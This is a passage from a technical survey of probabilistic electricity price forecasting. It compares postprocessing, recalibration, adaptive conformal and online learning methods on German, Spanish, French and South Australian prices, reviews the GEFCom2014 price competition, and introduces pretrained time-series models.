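Lipiecki and Uniejewski (2025), in *Isotonic Quantile Regression Averaging for uncertainty quantification of electricity price forecasts*, compared seven postprocessing methods using the same point forecasts. For each hour in Germany from 2020 to 2024, they trained 25 small neural networks that differed only in the randomness of their training. They then fitted each method to the previous 364 days. Their own method, isotonic QRA, is QRA with nonnegative forecast coefficients, so a higher point forecast can never lower a quantile.

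The table gives the CRPS on the halved scale, the average pinball loss of the 1% and 99% quantiles over all five years, and the computing time for one day.

| Method | CRPS 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Loss at 1% and 99% | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation | 1.541 | 4.541 | 11.272 | 5.728 | 7.759 | 1.002 | 1 ms |
| Conformal prediction | 1.547 | 4.529 | 11.314 | 5.697 | 7.774 | 0.995 | 1 ms |
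| IDR | 1.582 | 4.681 | 11.428 | 5.023 | 7.779 | 1.180 | 100 ms |
| QRA | 1.633 | 4.705 | 11.763 | 5.396 | 7.782 | 1.088 | 30 s |
| QRM | 1.550 | 4.341 | 11.013 | 5.266 | 7.607 | 0.855 | 10 s |
| LASSO QRA | 1.521 | 4.219 | 11.003 | 5.103 | 7.492 | 0.788 | 600 s |
| Isotonic QRA | 1.521 | 4.225 | 11.014 | 5.134 | 7.482 | 0.781 | 20 s |

Historical simulation and conformal prediction had almost identical scores, even in the tails. Symmetry therefore hurt the forecasts much less here than in the ten-error example, probably because a year of German data contains large errors in both directions. Both methods had good coverage at the 96% and 98% levels, but the prices outside their intervals were unevenly split between above and below.

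Plain QRA had the worst CRPS in four of the five years. It estimated 26 coefficients for each quantile from only 364 days. A quantile regression normally passes exactly through as many past prices as it has coefficients. The fitted 1% quantile therefore followed the noise, passing through about 26 prices when only three or four should have been below it. QRM has only two coefficients and did much better.

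Isotonic QRA and LASSO QRA were better still, which suggests that averaging the forecasts loses information. Both methods gave most forecasts a coefficient of zero. They tended to use the lowest of the 25 forecasts for the low quantiles and the highest for the high quantiles, so the intervals could widen when the networks disagreed. The two methods were about equally accurate, but isotonic QRA was 30 times faster because it has no penalty to tune.

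IDR had the best CRPS in 2023 but the worst tail loss overall. Prices were stabilizing in 2023 after the crisis. Historical simulation still added errors from the crisis to every forecast, while IDR could base its distribution for a moderate forecast on past days with moderate forecasts. IDR cannot predict prices outside the range of those in its window, which is consistent with its poor tail loss.

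### Averaging over estimation windows

A short window adapts quickly to market changes but contains few errors. In the example with doubled volatility, after four weeks a 28-day window would be back at about 90% coverage, but a 182-day window would still be at 66%. In a stable market, however, the true coverage of a 90% conformal interval has a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points with 28 errors and 2.2 with 182. A short window may also contain too few errors for extreme quantiles, since a 98% conformal interval, which supplies the 1% and 99% quantiles, needs at least 49 past errors for its coverage guarantee to hold.

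The point model and the postprocessing method each have their own window, and forecasters can average over several windows at either stage instead of choosing one. *Postprocessing of point predictions for probabilistic forecasting of day-ahead electricity prices* (Arkadiusz Lipiecki, Bartosz Uniejewski and Rafał Weron, 2024) averages at both stages. It fits LEAR on four windows between 56 and 1,456 days, and the postprocessing method on windows of 28, 56, 91 and 182 days. It then averages the probabilities from the four postprocessing windows at each price level.

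The study isolates the effect of the second stage by comparing two benchmarks that used the same naive forecast with normal errors. One estimated the standard deviation from 182 days, and the other averaged over all four windows. In Germany, averaging lowered the CRPS by 1% to 5%, depending on the period. In 2021 and 2022, the two most turbulent years, it lowered losses in the tails by 10% and 5%, compared with 2% and 1% for the whole distribution. The improvement in CRPS was statistically significant in every period in both Germany and Spain.

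### Germany and Spain, 2019 to 2023

Lipiecki, Uniejewski and Weron used this set-up to compare postprocessing with DDNN-JSU. They forecast 99 percentiles for every hour from 27 June 2019 to the end of 2023. They applied QRM and conformal prediction to the average of the four LEAR forecasts. IDR worked better when they applied it to each LEAR forecast separately and averaged the resulting distributions. For a final forecast, they averaged the probabilities from the three methods.

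The CRPS for Germany, on the halved scale, was as follows:

| Period | LEAR, normal errors | LEAR, QRM | LEAR, conformal prediction | LEAR, IDR | Average of the three methods | DDNN-JSU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2019 to 2020 | 1.408 | 1.350 | 1.369 | 1.422 | 1.310 | 1.342 |
| 2021 | 4.370 | 4.189 | 4.399 | 4.389 | 3.970 | 5.395 |
| 2022 | 10.878 | 10.651 | 10.864 | 10.926 | 10.199 | 13.375 |
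| 2023 | 4.641 | 4.422 | 4.582 | 4.336 | 4.215 | 5.265 |

The results for Spain were similar, except in 2023:

| Period | LEAR, normal errors | LEAR, QRM | LEAR, conformal prediction | LEAR, IDR | Average of the three methods | DDNN-JSU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2019 to 2020 | 1.018 | 0.976 | 1.014 | 0.986 | 0.938 | 0.989 |
| 2021 | 4.166 | 4.034 | 4.208 | 4.179 | 3.832 | 4.627 |
| 2022 | 7.412 | 7.136 | 7.371 | 7.268 | 6.983 | 8.299 |
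| 2023 | 4.735 | 4.723 | 4.699 | 4.361 | 4.369 | 4.379 |

The average of the three methods had the best score in seven of the eight cases, and IDR was slightly better in the eighth, Spain in 2023. Over the whole test period, the average was significantly better than every other model in both markets. Its lead over DDNN-JSU in Germany was 2% in the first period, 26% in 2021, 24% in 2022 and 20% in 2023.

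Most of this lead came from LEAR rather than from postprocessing. With simple normal errors, LEAR scored 4.370 in 2021, while the network scored 5.395. This difference accounts for about 70% of the gap between the network and the three-method average in 2021, and the equivalent share for 2022 is nearly 80%. Two of LEAR's four estimation windows were shorter than three months, so part of its forecast could adjust quickly to rising gas prices. The study therefore does not show that postprocessing is generally better than having a network produce the distribution directly. Testing that would require postprocessing point forecasts from a similar network trained on the same windows.

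The LEAR columns show the benefit of postprocessing itself. Replacing normal errors with QRM lowered the German CRPS by 2% to 5%, and averaging all three methods lowered it by 6% to 9%. Conformal prediction alone was hardly better than normal errors. Both methods give symmetric intervals whose width does not change from one forecast to the next.

IDR often did poorly alone but contributed the most to the average. Shapley values measure this contribution by dividing the total improvement among the methods according to how much each one adds, averaged over all possible combinations of the others. In 2023, IDR's share was above 75% in both markets. Its distributions differed most from the others, so its errors were more likely to cancel theirs. Averaging probabilities also widens the distribution when the methods disagree, which probably helps when the individual intervals are too narrow.

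The timing of IDR's successes only partly fits this picture. It did well when prices returned to normal after a turbulent period, as in late 2023. But it also did well between May and September 2021, when prices were rising moderately, even though it cannot predict prices above those in its window. It was weak in Germany in the windows ending between August 2022 and April 2023, which covered the peak of the crisis.

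Postprocessing was also fast. For the full 4.5 years, conformal prediction and IDR each took less than half a minute and quantile regression took 10 to 15 minutes. The LEAR forecasts took up to three hours and DDNN-JSU more than six, on a 64-core server.

### Tail results and the network's old settings

The authors also scored the 20 most extreme percentiles separately, from 1% to 10% and from 90% to 99%. The next table gives the pinball loss for Germany:

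| Period | LEAR, QRM | LEAR, conformal prediction | LEAR, IDR | Average of the three methods | DDNN-JSU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2019 to 2020 | 0.602 | 0.655 | 0.648 | 0.575 | 0.555 |
| 2021 | 1.819 | 2.045 | 2.176 | 1.654 | 2.763 |
| 2022 | 4.579 | 4.631 | 4.985 | 4.327 | 6.321 |
| 2023 | 1.949 | 2.081 | 1.914 | 1.837 | 2.437 |

DDNN-JSU had the lowest tail loss in the calm first period, though its lead over the three-method average was not statistically significant. In 2021, after prices rose, its tail loss was 67% higher than the average's, a larger gap than the 36% in CRPS. In Spain, the three-method average had the lowest tail loss in every period except 2023, when IDR again led narrowly.

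This comparison may underestimate the network. Its weights changed as it learned from new data, but its size, learning rate and choice of inputs were tuned only on German prices from 2015 to 2018. Lipiecki, Uniejewski and Weron used the same settings for Spain because searching for new ones would have taken weeks. They suggest that more frequent tuning might have helped, and note that the network did best in the period directly after the tuning data.

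However, the energy crisis began soon after that period, so its effects are hard to separate from those of outdated settings. The Spanish results for 2023 suggest that old settings were not the only problem, because the network's CRPS was within 0.3% of the three-method average even though the settings were by then five years old and came from another country.

Lipiecki and Weron removed much of this disadvantage in their 2026 comparison of pretrained models. They retuned DDNN-JSU at the start of each calendar year, using the previous year to judge the settings, and ran four searches of 500 trials each. They capped the hidden layers at 512 neurons to save time. The settings for 2022 were still chosen using 2021 data, when gas was much cheaper for most of the year. Their other benchmark combined LEAR with conformal prediction and averaged over four estimation windows.

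### South Australia's five-minute prices

South Australia is a harder test than Germany or Spain because its prices are far more volatile. Cornell and colleagues forecast its five-minute prices from 2018 to 2021, up to 24 hours ahead. Ordinary QRA uses only point forecasts, so it cannot account for unusually high risk that appears only in another model's quantile forecasts. They therefore added quantile forecasts to the regression's inputs. For example, the regression predicted the 95% quantile by combining the 95% quantiles from several models.

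A linear quantile regression and three quantile regression forests produced quantiles, and a support vector machine produced a point forecast. The forests were trained on the last month, three months and year, respectively. The final regression learned its weights from the latest month and updated them every midnight. The table gives the pinball loss in Australian dollars per megawatt-hour.

| Quantile | Best single model | QRA | QRA with quantile inputs |
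|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 9.87 | 10.00 | 9.59 |
| 50% | 20.99 | 20.42 | 20.42 |
| 97.5% | 12.67 | 12.86 | 12.48 |

Ordinary QRA improved the median but was worse than the best single model in both tails. The combination with quantile inputs beat the best single model at all nine quantiles in the study. But the gains were small, with a CRPS of 37.02 for quantile inputs, 37.17 for ordinary QRA and 38.14 for the best single model.

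The forests also show why it helps to combine windows. Over the four years, the forest trained on a full year was more accurate at every quantile than the one trained on a month. But the one-month forest was better for a while around the start of 2020, which Cornell and colleagues connect with the beginning of the Covid-19 pandemic. A regression that updates its weights every day can give the short window more weight in such periods.

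Coverage was too low here as well. The 90% intervals of the best combination contained 85.8% of prices, and the 95% intervals contained 90.8%. The forecasts passed the Kupiec test only 28% of the time on average when it was run separately for each quantile and each of the day's 288 periods. Coverage was too high just after midnight and too low for most of the rest of the day. This happened because one step shifted the whole distribution towards the latest known price, which made the first few hours more predictable, but the intervals did not narrow to match.

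In 2021 the combination's median forecast had a mean absolute error of 41 dollars, compared with 224 for the market operator's forecast. The median absolute errors were much closer, at 17.3 and 18.2 dollars. The operator's much higher mean came from a small number of very large errors.

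## Correcting and updating forecasts after they are made

Many price distributions are miscalibrated, whether they come from postprocessing or a neural network. A forecaster can correct them without changing the model by using the PIT values of past forecasts, which show where each actual price fell within its predicted distribution.

### Quantile recalibration

Volodymyr Kuleshov, Nathan Fenner and Stefano Ermon proposed quantile recalibration in 2018. It learns a function T from past forecasts, where T(u) is the share of PIT values at or below u. For a calibrated forecaster T(u) = u. For anyone else, the corrected distribution is

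F_new(x) = T(F(x)).

Suppose 12% of past prices fell at or below the model's 5% quantile. Over 182 days at one hour, that is about 22 prices instead of the expected 9. Then T(0.05) = 0.12, and the model's 5% quantile becomes the 12% quantile of the corrected forecast. In the invented Wednesday forecast, the chance of a price at or below 28 EUR/MWh rises from 5% to 12%.

The forecast also needs a new 5% quantile, which must be lower than 28 EUR/MWh. If 5% of past prices fell at or below the model's 1.5% quantile, the forecast's 1.5% quantile becomes its new 5% quantile. For the Johnson SU distribution that resembled the Wednesday forecast, this is about 12 EUR/MWh. The correction relabels the model's quantiles without changing their order.

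### Errors that cancel across the price range

The map T is the same for every forecast, so it can correct only errors that all forecasts share. Suppose prices are near zero in half of the hours and near 100 EUR/MWh in the other half. The price falls below the forecast 5% quantile in 2% of the cheap hours and 8% of the expensive ones. The overall share is exactly 5%, so T(0.05) = 0.05 and recalibration leaves the 5% quantile unchanged in both groups.

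The result can be worse when the errors cancel only partly. If prices fall below the 5% quantile in 2% of cheap hours and 12% of expensive hours, and the overall share is 7%, the map relabels every 5% quantile as a 7% quantile. This improves the forecasts for expensive hours but worsens them for cheap hours, where the label should have been lowered to 2%.

### Recalibrating each part of the price range

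Wessel and Allen proposed outcome-conditional recalibration in 2026 to deal with this problem. The method has five steps.

1. **Split the price range.** For German prices, they used one interval for negative prices and four for the rest, each containing a quarter of the non-negative prices.
2. **Cut each forecast at the boundaries.** Within an interval from a to b, the conditional distribution is (F(x) − F(a)) / (F(b) − F(a)). It describes where the price would fall if it landed in that interval.
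3. **Recalibrate within each interval.** Take the past hours whose price landed there, calculate the PIT from the conditional distribution, and learn a separate map for the interval.
4. **Rescale the interval probabilities.** If a forecast gives interval j the probability pⱼ, the new probability is mⱼ = cⱼpⱼ / (c₁p₁ + … + c₅p₅). The constants c make the average new probability of each interval equal to its past frequency. An algorithm finds them by repeatedly multiplying each constant by the ratio of actual to forecast frequency.
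5. **Put the pieces back together.** The new probability of a price at or below x is the total probability of the lower intervals plus the recalibrated share of x's own interval.

Suppose a forecast gives a 10% chance of a negative price and a 4% chance of a price below −10 EUR/MWh. A negative price then has a 40% chance of being below −10. In the past, only 20% of negative prices fell below the level where the forecast expected 40% of them to fall, so the map changes 40% to 20%. If the rescaling also raises the chance of a negative price to 11%, the new chance of a price below −10 is 0.11 × 0.20 = 2.2%.

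### Why conditional PIT values do not reward exaggeration

Scoring forecasts only in the hours when extreme prices occurred would be simpler, but it would reward forecasts that exaggerate the chance of such prices. If only hours above 200 EUR/MWh count, a forecast of exactly 300 for every hour of the year will usually beat an honest forecast that gives such prices a 5% chance, because the score leaves out the thousands of hours when 300 was far too high.

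Conditional PIT values remove this incentive. Suppose the honest forecaster gives a 5% chance of a price above 200 and a 1% chance of one above 300. Given a price above 200, the chance of exceeding 300 is 1/5 = 20%. A forecaster who multiplies both probabilities by ten gets the same conditional chance, 10/50 = 20%, and so gains nothing. Comparing forecast and actual frequencies over all hours then shows that the 50% is too high. A forecaster who exaggerates how far prices rise above 200 gets too many low conditional PIT values.

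A perfect forecaster passes both checks, which is not true of coverage measured only on the highest prices.

### The German test of 2019 and 2020

Wessel and Allen applied the method to the DDNN-JSU network. Every week they learned the corrections from the previous 182 days of forecasts and applied them to the following week. They compared the method with quantile recalibration and with a 2022 method by Kuleshov and Shachi Deshpande that aims for calibration given the forecast.

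The calibration error in the table is the sum of squared differences between stated and actual shares at ten probability levels. The last column is the forecast number of negative prices divided by the actual number.

| Correction | CRPS | Calibration error, all prices | Calibration error, negative prices | Forecast / actual negative prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.65 | 0.0009 | 0.0611 | 0.94 |
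| Quantile recalibration | 2.67 | 0.0008 | 0.0636 | 0.97 |
| Kuleshov and Deshpande | 2.78 | 0.0006 | 0.1290 | 1.14 |
| Outcome-conditional | 2.70 | 0.0004 | 0.0051 | 1.05 |
| Outcome-conditional, then quantile | 2.71 | 0.0010 | 0.0082 | 1.04 |

The uncorrected forecasts were already well calibrated overall, so quantile recalibration had almost nothing to correct. Among negative prices, however, the forecast probabilities typically differed from the observed frequencies by about 8 percentage points, because the uncorrected network predicted prices further below zero than those that occurred. Outcome-conditional recalibration reduced this difference to about 2 points.

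All of this improvement came from the third step. The network already predicted roughly the right number of negative prices, and the rescaling only changed a 6% shortfall into a 5% excess.

The CRPS rose by 1.9%, which Wessel and Allen consider negligible, but how much it matters depends on the user. A battery operator who charges at negative prices may accept the increase, but a retailer worried about expensive evenings gets a slightly worse forecast in return for a correction elsewhere. Negative prices made up only a few percent of hours, so much of the increase probably came from noise in the maps for the other four intervals. Testing a version with just two intervals, above and below zero, would show whether the extra intervals are worth keeping.

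### Few negative hours and a calm market

A 182-day window contains 4,368 hourly prices. About 83 of them are negative at the average rate for 2015 to 2020 (1.9%), and about 150 at the 2020 rate. Negative prices tend to come in runs on windy or sunny days, so the number of independent events is much smaller. At the average rate, a separate map for each hour would be fitted to only three or four negative prices. Pooling the hours is therefore hard to avoid, but a pooled map cannot correct errors that differ between 3:00 and 14:00.

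The forecaster also has to choose the intervals in advance. Wessel and Allen tested the German forecasts on the same negative-price interval they had used for the correction. In their experiments on ten standard datasets from outside the electricity market, the correction also improved forecasts on other intervals. But a single map for all negative prices could be wrong below −100 EUR/MWh, because very few prices that low are available to fit it.

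The test ended before the price rise of 2021 and 2022. If the forecaster had kept the 2019 boundaries, nearly every price in 2022 would have fallen in the top interval, and the method would have worked much like ordinary recalibration. Updating the boundaries would help, but the maps would still be based on the previous six months. Negative prices can change faster than that. In July 2026, they were on average much closer to zero than in June.

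### Conformal intervals that widen after a miss

Adaptive conformal inference reacts to each new price. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced it in 2021. It adjusts the miss rate α that conformal prediction uses to set the width of an interval:

α(t + 1) = α(t) + γ × (target miss rate − miss(t)),

where miss(t) is 1 if the last price fell outside its interval and 0 otherwise. The step size γ determines how strongly the method reacts.

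With a target of 10% and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers α from 0.10 to 0.055, so the next interval is about as wide as an ordinary 94.5% interval. Each hit raises α by 0.005, so nine hits undo one miss. These adjustments therefore balance in the long run only if one price in ten is a miss. A day-ahead forecaster can apply the rule separately to each hour of the day, since Tuesday's prices are already public when bidding for Wednesday closes.

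However prices behave, the rule's coverage over N forecasts differs from its target by at most 2/(γN). For one hour of the day over a year (N = 365) with γ = 0.05, this limit is 11 percentage points, so a 90% interval is sure to cover at least 79% of prices. With γ = 0.01 the limit is 55 points, which is too loose to be useful.

Three misses in a row lower α from 0.10 to −0.035. The method then produces an infinitely wide interval, which is certain to contain the next price but gives a trader no information about it.

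### French prices before and after September 2021

Dutot, Zaffran and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive probabilistic forecasting of French electricity spot prices*, tested adaptive methods on prices from 2020 and 2021, when the energy crisis was beginning. They forecast prices for five hours of the day using several kinds of quantile model, with inputs including the announced availability of French nuclear plants. Only two kinds of model reached their intended coverage before September 2021, and none did afterwards, even though the researchers kept refitting them on recent data.

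Ordinary conformal prediction did not solve the problem in either period. It takes past errors from a model fitted on older data, and when prices are rising, those errors differ from the errors of the newly fitted model that makes tomorrow's forecast. Dutot and colleagues therefore refitted the model before each day for which they recorded an error, so that every error came from a true one-day-ahead forecast. This version, OSSCP-horizon, reached the target before September 2021 and, with a linear model, came considerably closer to it afterwards.

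They also tried AgACI, a method from *Adaptive Conformal Predictions for Time Series* (2022) that runs the adaptive rule with several step sizes and combines the resulting intervals according to their past performance. It improved coverage further after September 2021, but coverage remained too low. The best results came from combining the AgACI intervals of different models and estimation windows. After September 2021, this combination had about the same coverage as a plain average of all the forecasts, with narrower intervals.

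The weights in the final layer changed abruptly during identifiable events. Very negative prices on Easter Monday 2020, during the first Covid-19 lockdown, mainly affected the weights for the lower ends of the intervals. A run of high prices in September 2020, when wind and nuclear output were low, affected the weights for the upper ends. This difference supports weighting the two ends separately, because a model that handles negative prices well may predict spikes poorly.

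### Updating a regression one day at a time

Conformal methods adjust the intervals around a model. Online distributional regression updates the model itself. Hirsch, Berrisch and Ziel (2024), in *Online Distributional Regression*, start from a regression in which every parameter of the price distribution, such as its centre and spread, has its own coefficients. Refitting it every day on the full history is slow. Their algorithm discards the history and keeps only a matrix G and a vector h for each parameter:

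G_new = (1 − γ) × G + w × xᵀx,

h_new = (1 − γ) × h + w × xᵀz.

Here x is the row of today's inputs, z the value to be explained and w its weight. With a normal distribution, z is the price when updating the centre and the squared forecast error when updating the variance. The algorithm then recalculates the coefficients from G and h, with an optional LASSO penalty. The forgetting factor γ gradually reduces the influence of old days, and γ = 1/256 gives the model an effective memory of about 256 days.

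In the simplest model, which has only a constant, the update adds γ times the latest error to that constant. An error of 100 EUR/MWh raises the next forecast by 0.4 EUR/MWh if γ is 1/256 and by 5 EUR/MWh if γ is 1/20.

Hirsch and colleagues compared this with daily refitting on German prices from mid-2019 to the end of 2020. The CRPS is on the full scale, and the times are for the whole test.

| Distribution (LASSO) | CRPS, refitted | CRPS, online | Coverage of 80% interval, refitted | Coverage, online | Minutes, refitted | Minutes, online |
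|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, centre and spread vary | 2.898 | 2.898 | 76.7% | 78.8% | 95.7 | 1.4 |
| Student t, centre and spread vary | 2.869 | 2.892 | 75.0% | 77.6% | 145.3 | 1.7 |
| Student t, tails vary too | 2.863 | 2.893 | 74.9% | 77.6% | 207.8 | 3.1 |

Online updating was about 70 to 85 times faster and at most 1% less accurate. It also brought coverage two to three percentage points closer to the target. Its main benefit here was therefore speed, although forgetting older data might have helped more in a turbulent test period. On the halved scale, the Student t scores are about 1.45, compared with 1.299 for DDNN-JSU in the original test over the same months.

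The fitted models are also consistent with the supply-curve explanation of price risk, since the estimated spread was largest when residual load was very high or very low.

More flexible distributions can fail badly when updated online. A Johnson SU regression without the LASSO penalty, with all four parameters varying, had a CRPS of 4.2 when refitted daily and above 10,000 when updated online. One reason may be that a single extreme price is not enough to determine whether the spread, the skewness or the tails have changed. The algorithm tends to make the largest adjustment to whichever parameter it updates first.

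These models describe each hour separately. *Online Multivariate Regularized Distributional Regression for High-dimensional Probabilistic Electricity Price Forecasting* (2025) extends the approach to the joint distribution of the day's 24 prices, which battery operators need.

### CRPS learning

A forecaster with several models can leave them unchanged and update only their weights. CRPS learning does this separately for each quantile, so one model can dominate the median and another the upper tail. Berrisch and Ziel (2023), in *Multivariate Probabilistic CRPS Learning with an Application to Day-Ahead Electricity Prices*, extended it to weights that also vary by hour. The basic update is

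new weight = old weight × exp(−η × pinball loss),

after which the forecaster divides all the weights by their sum. Suppose two models have equal weights for the 95% quantile, and their latest losses are 2 and 5 EUR/MWh. With a learning rate η of 0.1, the new weights are 57% and 43%.

The version that performed best, Bernstein online aggregation, sets the learning rate from the size and variability of past differences in loss. Berrisch and Ziel added a forgetting factor, which reduces the influence of old losses, and smoothing, which keeps the weights of neighbouring quantiles and hours similar. They combined eight neural networks on German prices over the same 554 days as the original DDNN-JSU test, with these results on the halved scale:

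| Forecast | CRPS |
|---|---|
| Best single network | 1.374 |
| Network with the lowest loss the day before | 1.3752 |
| Equal weights | 1.295 |
| Learned weights | 1.2936 |
| Learned weights with forgetting | 1.2855 |
| Learned weights with forgetting and smoothing | 1.2845 |

Combining the networks' forecasts with equal weights improved on the best single network by almost 6%. Learning the weights gained another 0.8%, which was statistically significant but less than half the amount by which outcome-conditional recalibration worsened the CRPS. Nearly all of this additional gain depended on forgetting older performance, which suggests that the ranking of the networks changed over time. The weights shifted in spring 2020, around the start of strict Covid-19 measures in Germany.

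Better weights did not fix the calibration. The combined forecasts still failed the Kupiec test at some hours, mostly at night, and all the combinations had similar coverage. Minimising pinball losses targets calibration only indirectly, and a weighted average of eight networks with the same fault is likely to have that fault too.

*Combining predictive distributions of electricity prices* (Nitka and Weron, 2023) combines LEAR-based forecasts with those from four of the networks. CRPS learning gave a significantly better CRPS than equal weights, but worse forecasts for the lowest few percentiles. There is little evidence about which model is better at extreme quantiles, so learned weights can easily be wrong there. CRPS learning took about 500 times as long as equal weighting, but still under 20 seconds on a laptop.

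### Reacting quickly and chasing noise

Every method in this section has a setting that determines how quickly older data lose influence. Adaptive conformal inference illustrates the problems caused by setting this rate too high or too low. In the earlier example, the standard deviation of the errors suddenly doubles and the coverage of a 90% interval drops to 59%. The table gives rough calculations for this example with two step sizes, assuming that the record of past errors stays the same.

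| Step size γ | Time until coverage is back at 80% | Standard deviation of the true miss rate in a stable market |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about six weeks | 2 points |
| 0.05 | a little over a week | 5 points |

Conformal prediction with a 182-day window needed about three months to recover as much. But when the adaptive rule uses γ = 0.05, an interval that should miss 10% of prices will often have a true miss rate near 5% or 15%, even if the market never changes. *Adaptive Conformal Predictions for Time Series* proves that the adaptive rule makes intervals less efficient than ordinary conformal prediction does when the errors are exchangeable.

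The fast version also regains some of its coverage through infinite intervals, which nobody could use. After the change, an interval built from the old errors needs an α of about 0.001 to cover 90% of prices. A single miss then makes α negative, and the interval is infinite for roughly the next nine days. Adding recent errors to the record reduces this problem, because the intervals no longer depend on α alone to adapt to the change.

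An alternative is to shrink the step with each update. *Online selective conformal inference* (2025) does this on French prices from 2019, with a step of 10 × t^(−3/4), where t is the number of updates. The step is 0.32 after 100 updates and about 0.01 after 8,760, which is a year of hourly updates. This suits a market that becomes more stable, but the method will respond slowly to a crisis that begins once the step is small.

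Fast updating can also make regression forecasts overconfident. Hirsch and colleagues warn that if the centre of the distribution adapts too aggressively, the model underestimates the spread. A centre that follows every price leaves only small errors from which to estimate the spread. They suggest that the centre and the spread could have different forgetting factors. In their simulations, where the true coefficients changed after 1,000 observations on average, an effective memory of 256 observations worked best. Electricity markets do not change on such a regular schedule, so this result does not show how long the memory should be for prices.

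Relying on only the most recent performance can make a forecast worse. With the eight German networks, using whichever network had done best the day before gave a CRPS 6% worse than weighting all eight equally, which requires no learning.

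## The 2014 competition and the pretrained models of 2025 and 2026

A weighted combination of models also helped win the price track of the Global Energy Forecasting Competition 2014 (GEFCom2014). *Probabilistic energy forecasting* (Hong, Pinson and colleagues, 2016) reports that the competition had four tracks, on load, prices, wind power and solar power, and attracted 581 participants from 61 countries. Researchers still test models on its price data. In 2026, Pan and Ezzat compared the 2014 entries with pretrained models.

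### One zone, 15 days and 99 quantiles

Participants forecast the next day's hourly prices in a single American price zone. They submitted 99 quantiles, from 1% to 99%, for each of the 24 hours, and the organisers scored them by pinball loss. Weron (2015), in *Advances in probabilistic forecasting of electricity loads and prices*, counts 287 contestants in the price track.

The only outside inputs were two load forecasts, for the zone and the whole system. Participants received no weather forecasts, fuel prices or outage reports. Tao Hong, one of the organisers, later wrote that they had hoped for a realistic price track but had to settle for a simplified one (Hong (2016), in *EEM2016 electricity price forecasting competition*).

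The competition ran in late 2014, but its price data ended in December 2013, so participants forecast days that had already passed. The organisers released the data in weekly instalments to keep later prices hidden. Each of the 15 rounds covered one day, and 12 rounds counted towards the final rating. The ranking is therefore based on only 288 hourly prices.

### How the leading teams made their quantiles

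The winners were Pierre Gaillard, Yannig Goude and Raphaël Nédellec of the French utility EDF, who competed as Tololo. One of their methods, which Gaillard, Goude and Nédellec (2015), in *Probabilistic load and price forecasting*, describe, uses generalised additive models. These models add up a smooth curve for each input, for example

expected price = f₁(zonal load) + f₂(system load) + f₃(yesterday's price) + …

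The load curves can become steeper at high load, as the supply curve does. Fitting such curves separately for every quantile caused numerical problems, so the team worked in three steps:

1. Fit an additive model to the price, which gives the expected price m.
2. Fit a second additive model to the squared errors, which gives their expected variance v.
3. For each probability τ, fit q(τ) = β₀(τ) + β₁(τ) × m + β₂(τ) × v by minimising the pinball loss.

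Two hours with the same expected price can then have intervals of different widths if their values of v differ. A quantile regression on a single point forecast gives both hours the same interval.

EDF also combined 13 simpler models. *Some Statistical Modeling Problems at EDF* (Goude, Nédellec and Hebrail, 2015) lists six autoregressive models, two linear regressions, two additive models, two random forests and a gradient boosting model, which adds up many small decision trees. Some of the autoregressive models switched coefficients when the average price had changed over the past week, and others removed spikes before fitting. The team updated the models' weights using the pinball loss, much as CRPS learning does. A weighted average cannot exceed its highest input, which is a problem for a 99% quantile, so EDF extended the method to general linear combinations.

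Katarzyna Maciejowska and Jakub Nowotarski came second as Team Poland with a hybrid model based on quantile regression averaging. Their 2016 paper, *A hybrid model for GEFCom2014 probabilistic electricity price forecasting*, divides the model into blocks for point forecasting, pre-filtering, quantile regression and post-processing, so that a forecaster can improve one block without changing the others.

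Team Poland's point forecasts used a regression in which the weight on yesterday's price depends on the day of the week. Sunday's prices can count for less in Monday's forecast than Monday's prices do in Tuesday's. Monday's forecast also uses Friday's price at the same hour. Weron (2016), in *Advances in forecasting of wholesale electricity prices*, compared this regression with one that has fixed weights and ordinary weekday indicators, and found almost no difference in accuracy over about two years of the competition's data. The weekly-weighted mean absolute error was 11.25 with the changing weights, 11.23 with fixed weights and 14.72 for the naive benchmark.

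Grzegorz Dudek came third with a neural network. The fourth-placed team, from the company C3 Energy, used quantile regression on radial basis functions. Such a function has the form

exp(−‖x − c‖² / (2s²)),

where x contains the inputs for the hour and c is a reference point. Its value is near 1 when the inputs resemble the reference point and near 0 when they do not, and s determines how quickly it falls. A regression on many of these functions is still linear in its coefficients, but its forecasts can follow a curved relationship between load and price.

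### Ratings and the tenth task

An entry's score for each task is the percentage by which its loss was below the organisers' benchmark's loss. The final ratings that Pan and Ezzat reproduce match a weighted average of these scores, with weights rising from 1 for the first task to 12 for the last. The last column of the table shows the ratings recalculated without the tenth task.

| Place | Team | Rating | Score on the tenth task | Rating without the tenth task |
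|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | EDF (Tololo) | 71.7% | −4% | 82.8% |
| 2 | Team Poland | 67.7% | −42% | 83.9% |
| 3 | Dudek (GMD) | 67.1% | 28% | 72.9% |
| 4 | C3 Energy | 65.0% | −8% | 75.7% |
| 5 | Frank Lemke (pat1) | 64.5% | −29% | 78.3% |

Four of the top five did worse than the benchmark on the tenth task. Without that task, Team Poland would have finished ahead of EDF, and Dudek would have been last of the five.

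The price probably did not spike that day. If the three rounds that did not count came first, the tenth scored task was round 13. The price axis in Weron's chart for round 13 runs only from 20 to 100 dollars per megawatt-hour, while the axis for round 15 reaches 250.

A more likely explanation is that the benchmark happened to be close to the actual prices. Scores depend heavily on the benchmark. Most entries scored above 90% on both the eighth and ninth tasks, which means the benchmark's loss was more than ten times theirs. On the tenth task, 8 of the 15 listed entries did worse than the benchmark, as did all the pretrained models that Pan and Ezzat tested later. But an unusual daily pattern within the normal price range could have produced the same scores, so the scores alone do not establish the cause.

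### How a pretrained model forecasts an unfamiliar market

Forecasters fit LEAR, DDNN-JSU and the 2014 entries to prices from the market they are forecasting. A pretrained model's developers train it once, on other data, and a forecaster can then apply it to a new market without changing its weights, which is called zero-shot forecasting. The forecaster still needs past prices because the model's input, called the context, includes them. For example, Lipiecki and Weron gave most of their models 1,449 days of market data and moved this window forward every day.

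These models are mostly Transformers, the type of neural network used in chatbots. A Transformer combines pieces of the context with weights that depend on their content. For example, when it forecasts a windy Sunday, it might give large weights to past windy Sundays.

Time-series models learn to continue sequences of numbers from many fields, such as retail sales, traffic and weather. The original Chronos model, which Lettner and colleagues describe, divides a series by its average size and sorts the values into numbered bins. It then predicts the next bin number, as a language model predicts the next word. Repeating this for 24 hours gives one possible price path, and many paths give a distribution. Its successor, Chronos-2, outputs quantiles directly.

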